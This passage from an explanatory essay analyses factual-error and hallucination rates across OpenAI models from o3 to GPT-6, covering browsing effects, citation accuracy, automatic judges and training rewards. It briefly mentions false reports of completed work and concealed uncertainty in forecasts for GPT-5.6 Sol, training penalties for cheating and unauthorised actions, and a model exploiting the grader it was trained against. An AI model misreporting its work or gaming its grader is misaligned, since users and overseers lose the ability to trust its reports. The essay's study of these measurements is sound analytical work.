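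### From o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, made more errors than its predecessor on PersonQA, a test that records how often a model answers questions about people correctly and how often incorrectly. OpenAI later gave o3 browsing to compare it with ChatGPT agent, which can always browse, and reported better results for o3 than in o3's own system card. This suggests that some of o3's errors came from not having documents to consult.

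OpenAI released GPT-5 later in 2025 as a family of models. It describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. The table uses data from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column assumes that every claim was counted as either correct or incorrect.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response (calculated) |
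|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

Incorrect claims per response fell by about 70% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, while correct claims fell by only 6%. By the calculation used earlier for preference training, making fewer claims explains about a fifth of the fall in incorrect claims, so the improvement came mostly from making more accurate claims. Making fewer claims explains about two-fifths of the smaller fall from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main.

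All four models could browse, so access to documents can't explain the difference between generations. The difference could come from better searching, more careful reading, more knowledge, a reward for accuracy or a greater willingness to leave out doubtful claims.

The table also offers evidence about why reasoning models had been hallucinating more. With browsing on, o3 was no more accurate than GPT-4o, but gpt-5-thinking made incorrect claims at less than half the rate of gpt-5-main. Reasoning before answering evidently doesn't have to make a model less accurate. This fits the Meta team's suspicion that the problem came from what developers trained these models on, though the GPT-5 figures don't show what OpenAI did differently.

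### Turning browsing off

Figures for the next two updates allow a rough comparison of the effects of browsing and training. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats error rates that Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation, and these rates apparently come from tests without browsing. Aigazine reports lower rates for the same three models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Those tests probably had browsing on, since Mashable also reported that browsing lowered GPT-5.2's rate.

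| Model | Error rate, browsing off | Responses with a major error, browsing probably on | Reduction (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% | 47% |

The last column is meaningful only if both sets of figures count responses with a major error, which seems likely but isn't certain. If they do, browsing lowered GPT-5's error rate by 9.5 points, and two rounds of model updates lowered the rate without browsing by 5.9 points, so both helped a good deal. Browsing cut GPT-5.2's error rate by less than half.

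GPT-5.1 was more accurate than GPT-5 without browsing but less accurate with it. Length may be part of the reason, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, OpenAI reports an average answer of 2,904 characters for GPT-5, 4,222 for GPT-5.1 and 2,645 for GPT-5.2. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the share of individual claims that were incorrect also rose from 1.1% to 1.5% and then fell to 0.8%. GPT-5.1 may be better than GPT-5 at recalling facts, or at leaving out doubtful ones, but worse at using sources.

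These percentages can't be combined with the earlier ones into a longer trend. In the comparison with o3, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of responses. In the comparison with GPT-5.2, the same model's figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. It would be strange for one model's error rate per claim to fall by about three quarters while its share of responses with a major error rose by about half, so the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error must have changed. OpenAI cautions readers about its safety scores because its graders and datasets also change over time.

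### Errors that browsing leaves behind

An assistant that browses can rely on a bad source, misreport a good one or make a claim without a source. OpenAI's published rates combine these errors, and the same models look much less accurate in independent measurements of their citations. OpenAI found a major false claim in about 5% of GPT-5's responses, whereas Seo and colleagues judged that about 40% of its citations misrepresented the cited page.

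Both results can be right because the two tests count different things. If GPT-5 gives the correct year for a treaty but links to a page that doesn't mention it, Seo and colleagues would count a bad citation, while OpenAI would count a correct claim. If GPT-5 repeats a false date from an unreliable blog, the cited page supports the claim, but the claim is wrong. Correct claims with citations that didn't support them were common in Oumi's test of Google's search summaries.

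A bad citation matters to users even when the claim is true, because it makes the claim harder to check and people tend to trust cited answers anyway. But a citation error rate can't replace a rate of false claims as evidence about hallucination. Grading citations also misses uncited claims. OpenAI's approach would count an uncited claim if the grader found it false, but its combined rate doesn't show how many of the errors are uncited false claims.

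### Smaller steps in 2026

OpenAI also estimates how a new model will behave by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. An automatic judge then checks the new replies for problems. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false reports of completed work. Its comments imply that fabricated facts became somewhat more common, but it considers the risk small because the overall rate is very low and a larger share of the judge's flags in this category are false alarms.

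Low precision is a serious problem when errors are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a fabricated fact, and the judge catches it but also wrongly flags five others. Five of the six flags would then be false. OpenAI's difficulty gives some support to the premise that evaluators, even modern language models, struggle to recognise fabricated facts. It isn't evidence that this struggle causes fabrication. The judge also works from the model's written reasoning, so it might catch a false claim that the reasoning gives grounds to doubt but miss one that the model stated with confidence.

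OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) announced an update that would make the model "more reliable with facts" and its answers more focused. Van Weelie's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) reports that OpenAI found responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

Shorter answers could explain part of the 68% fall. Suppose 20% of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses had contained an error, and every claim was equally likely to be wrong. Shortening alone would then have to remove about 70% of the claims to produce that fall. That seems too much for an update meant to make answers more direct, so the accuracy of individual claims probably improved as well. OpenAI published the number of correct claims per response for GPT-5, and the same count here would help to settle the question. The comparison is also between two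 different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the August update.

### Did OpenAI use fact-checks as a reward?

Aigazine reports that OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.2 using an AI grader with web access, much like the fact-checkers that Meta and the University of Washington used as training rewards. The important question for the rater-limited hypothesis is whether OpenAI also used such a grader to score answers during training.

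The descriptions of training in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards don't settle whether raters' inability to check facts causes hallucination. In both, OpenAI says that reinforcement learning teaches its models to reason before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Neither description mentions a fact-checker or a penalty for false claims. For Astra, OpenAI also says that its alignment improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, and that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Both the data and the grading therefore changed, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the new grading covered factual accuracy.

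The smaller models in the series add little evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* says they were trained with methods similar to Astra's and lists factuality, coding and computer use among the abilities that improved.

Given this silence, the fall in errors after o3 could have very different explanations. OpenAI may have rewarded answers that passed a search-based check, in which case better-informed evaluators would have reduced errors at large scale. It may instead have given more credit for admitting uncertainty, as its own researchers recommended. Or the newer models may have learned more facts and become better at searching. If OpenAI did train against a fact-checker, a different grader or people would also need to check its published error rates, because a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the grader used to train it.
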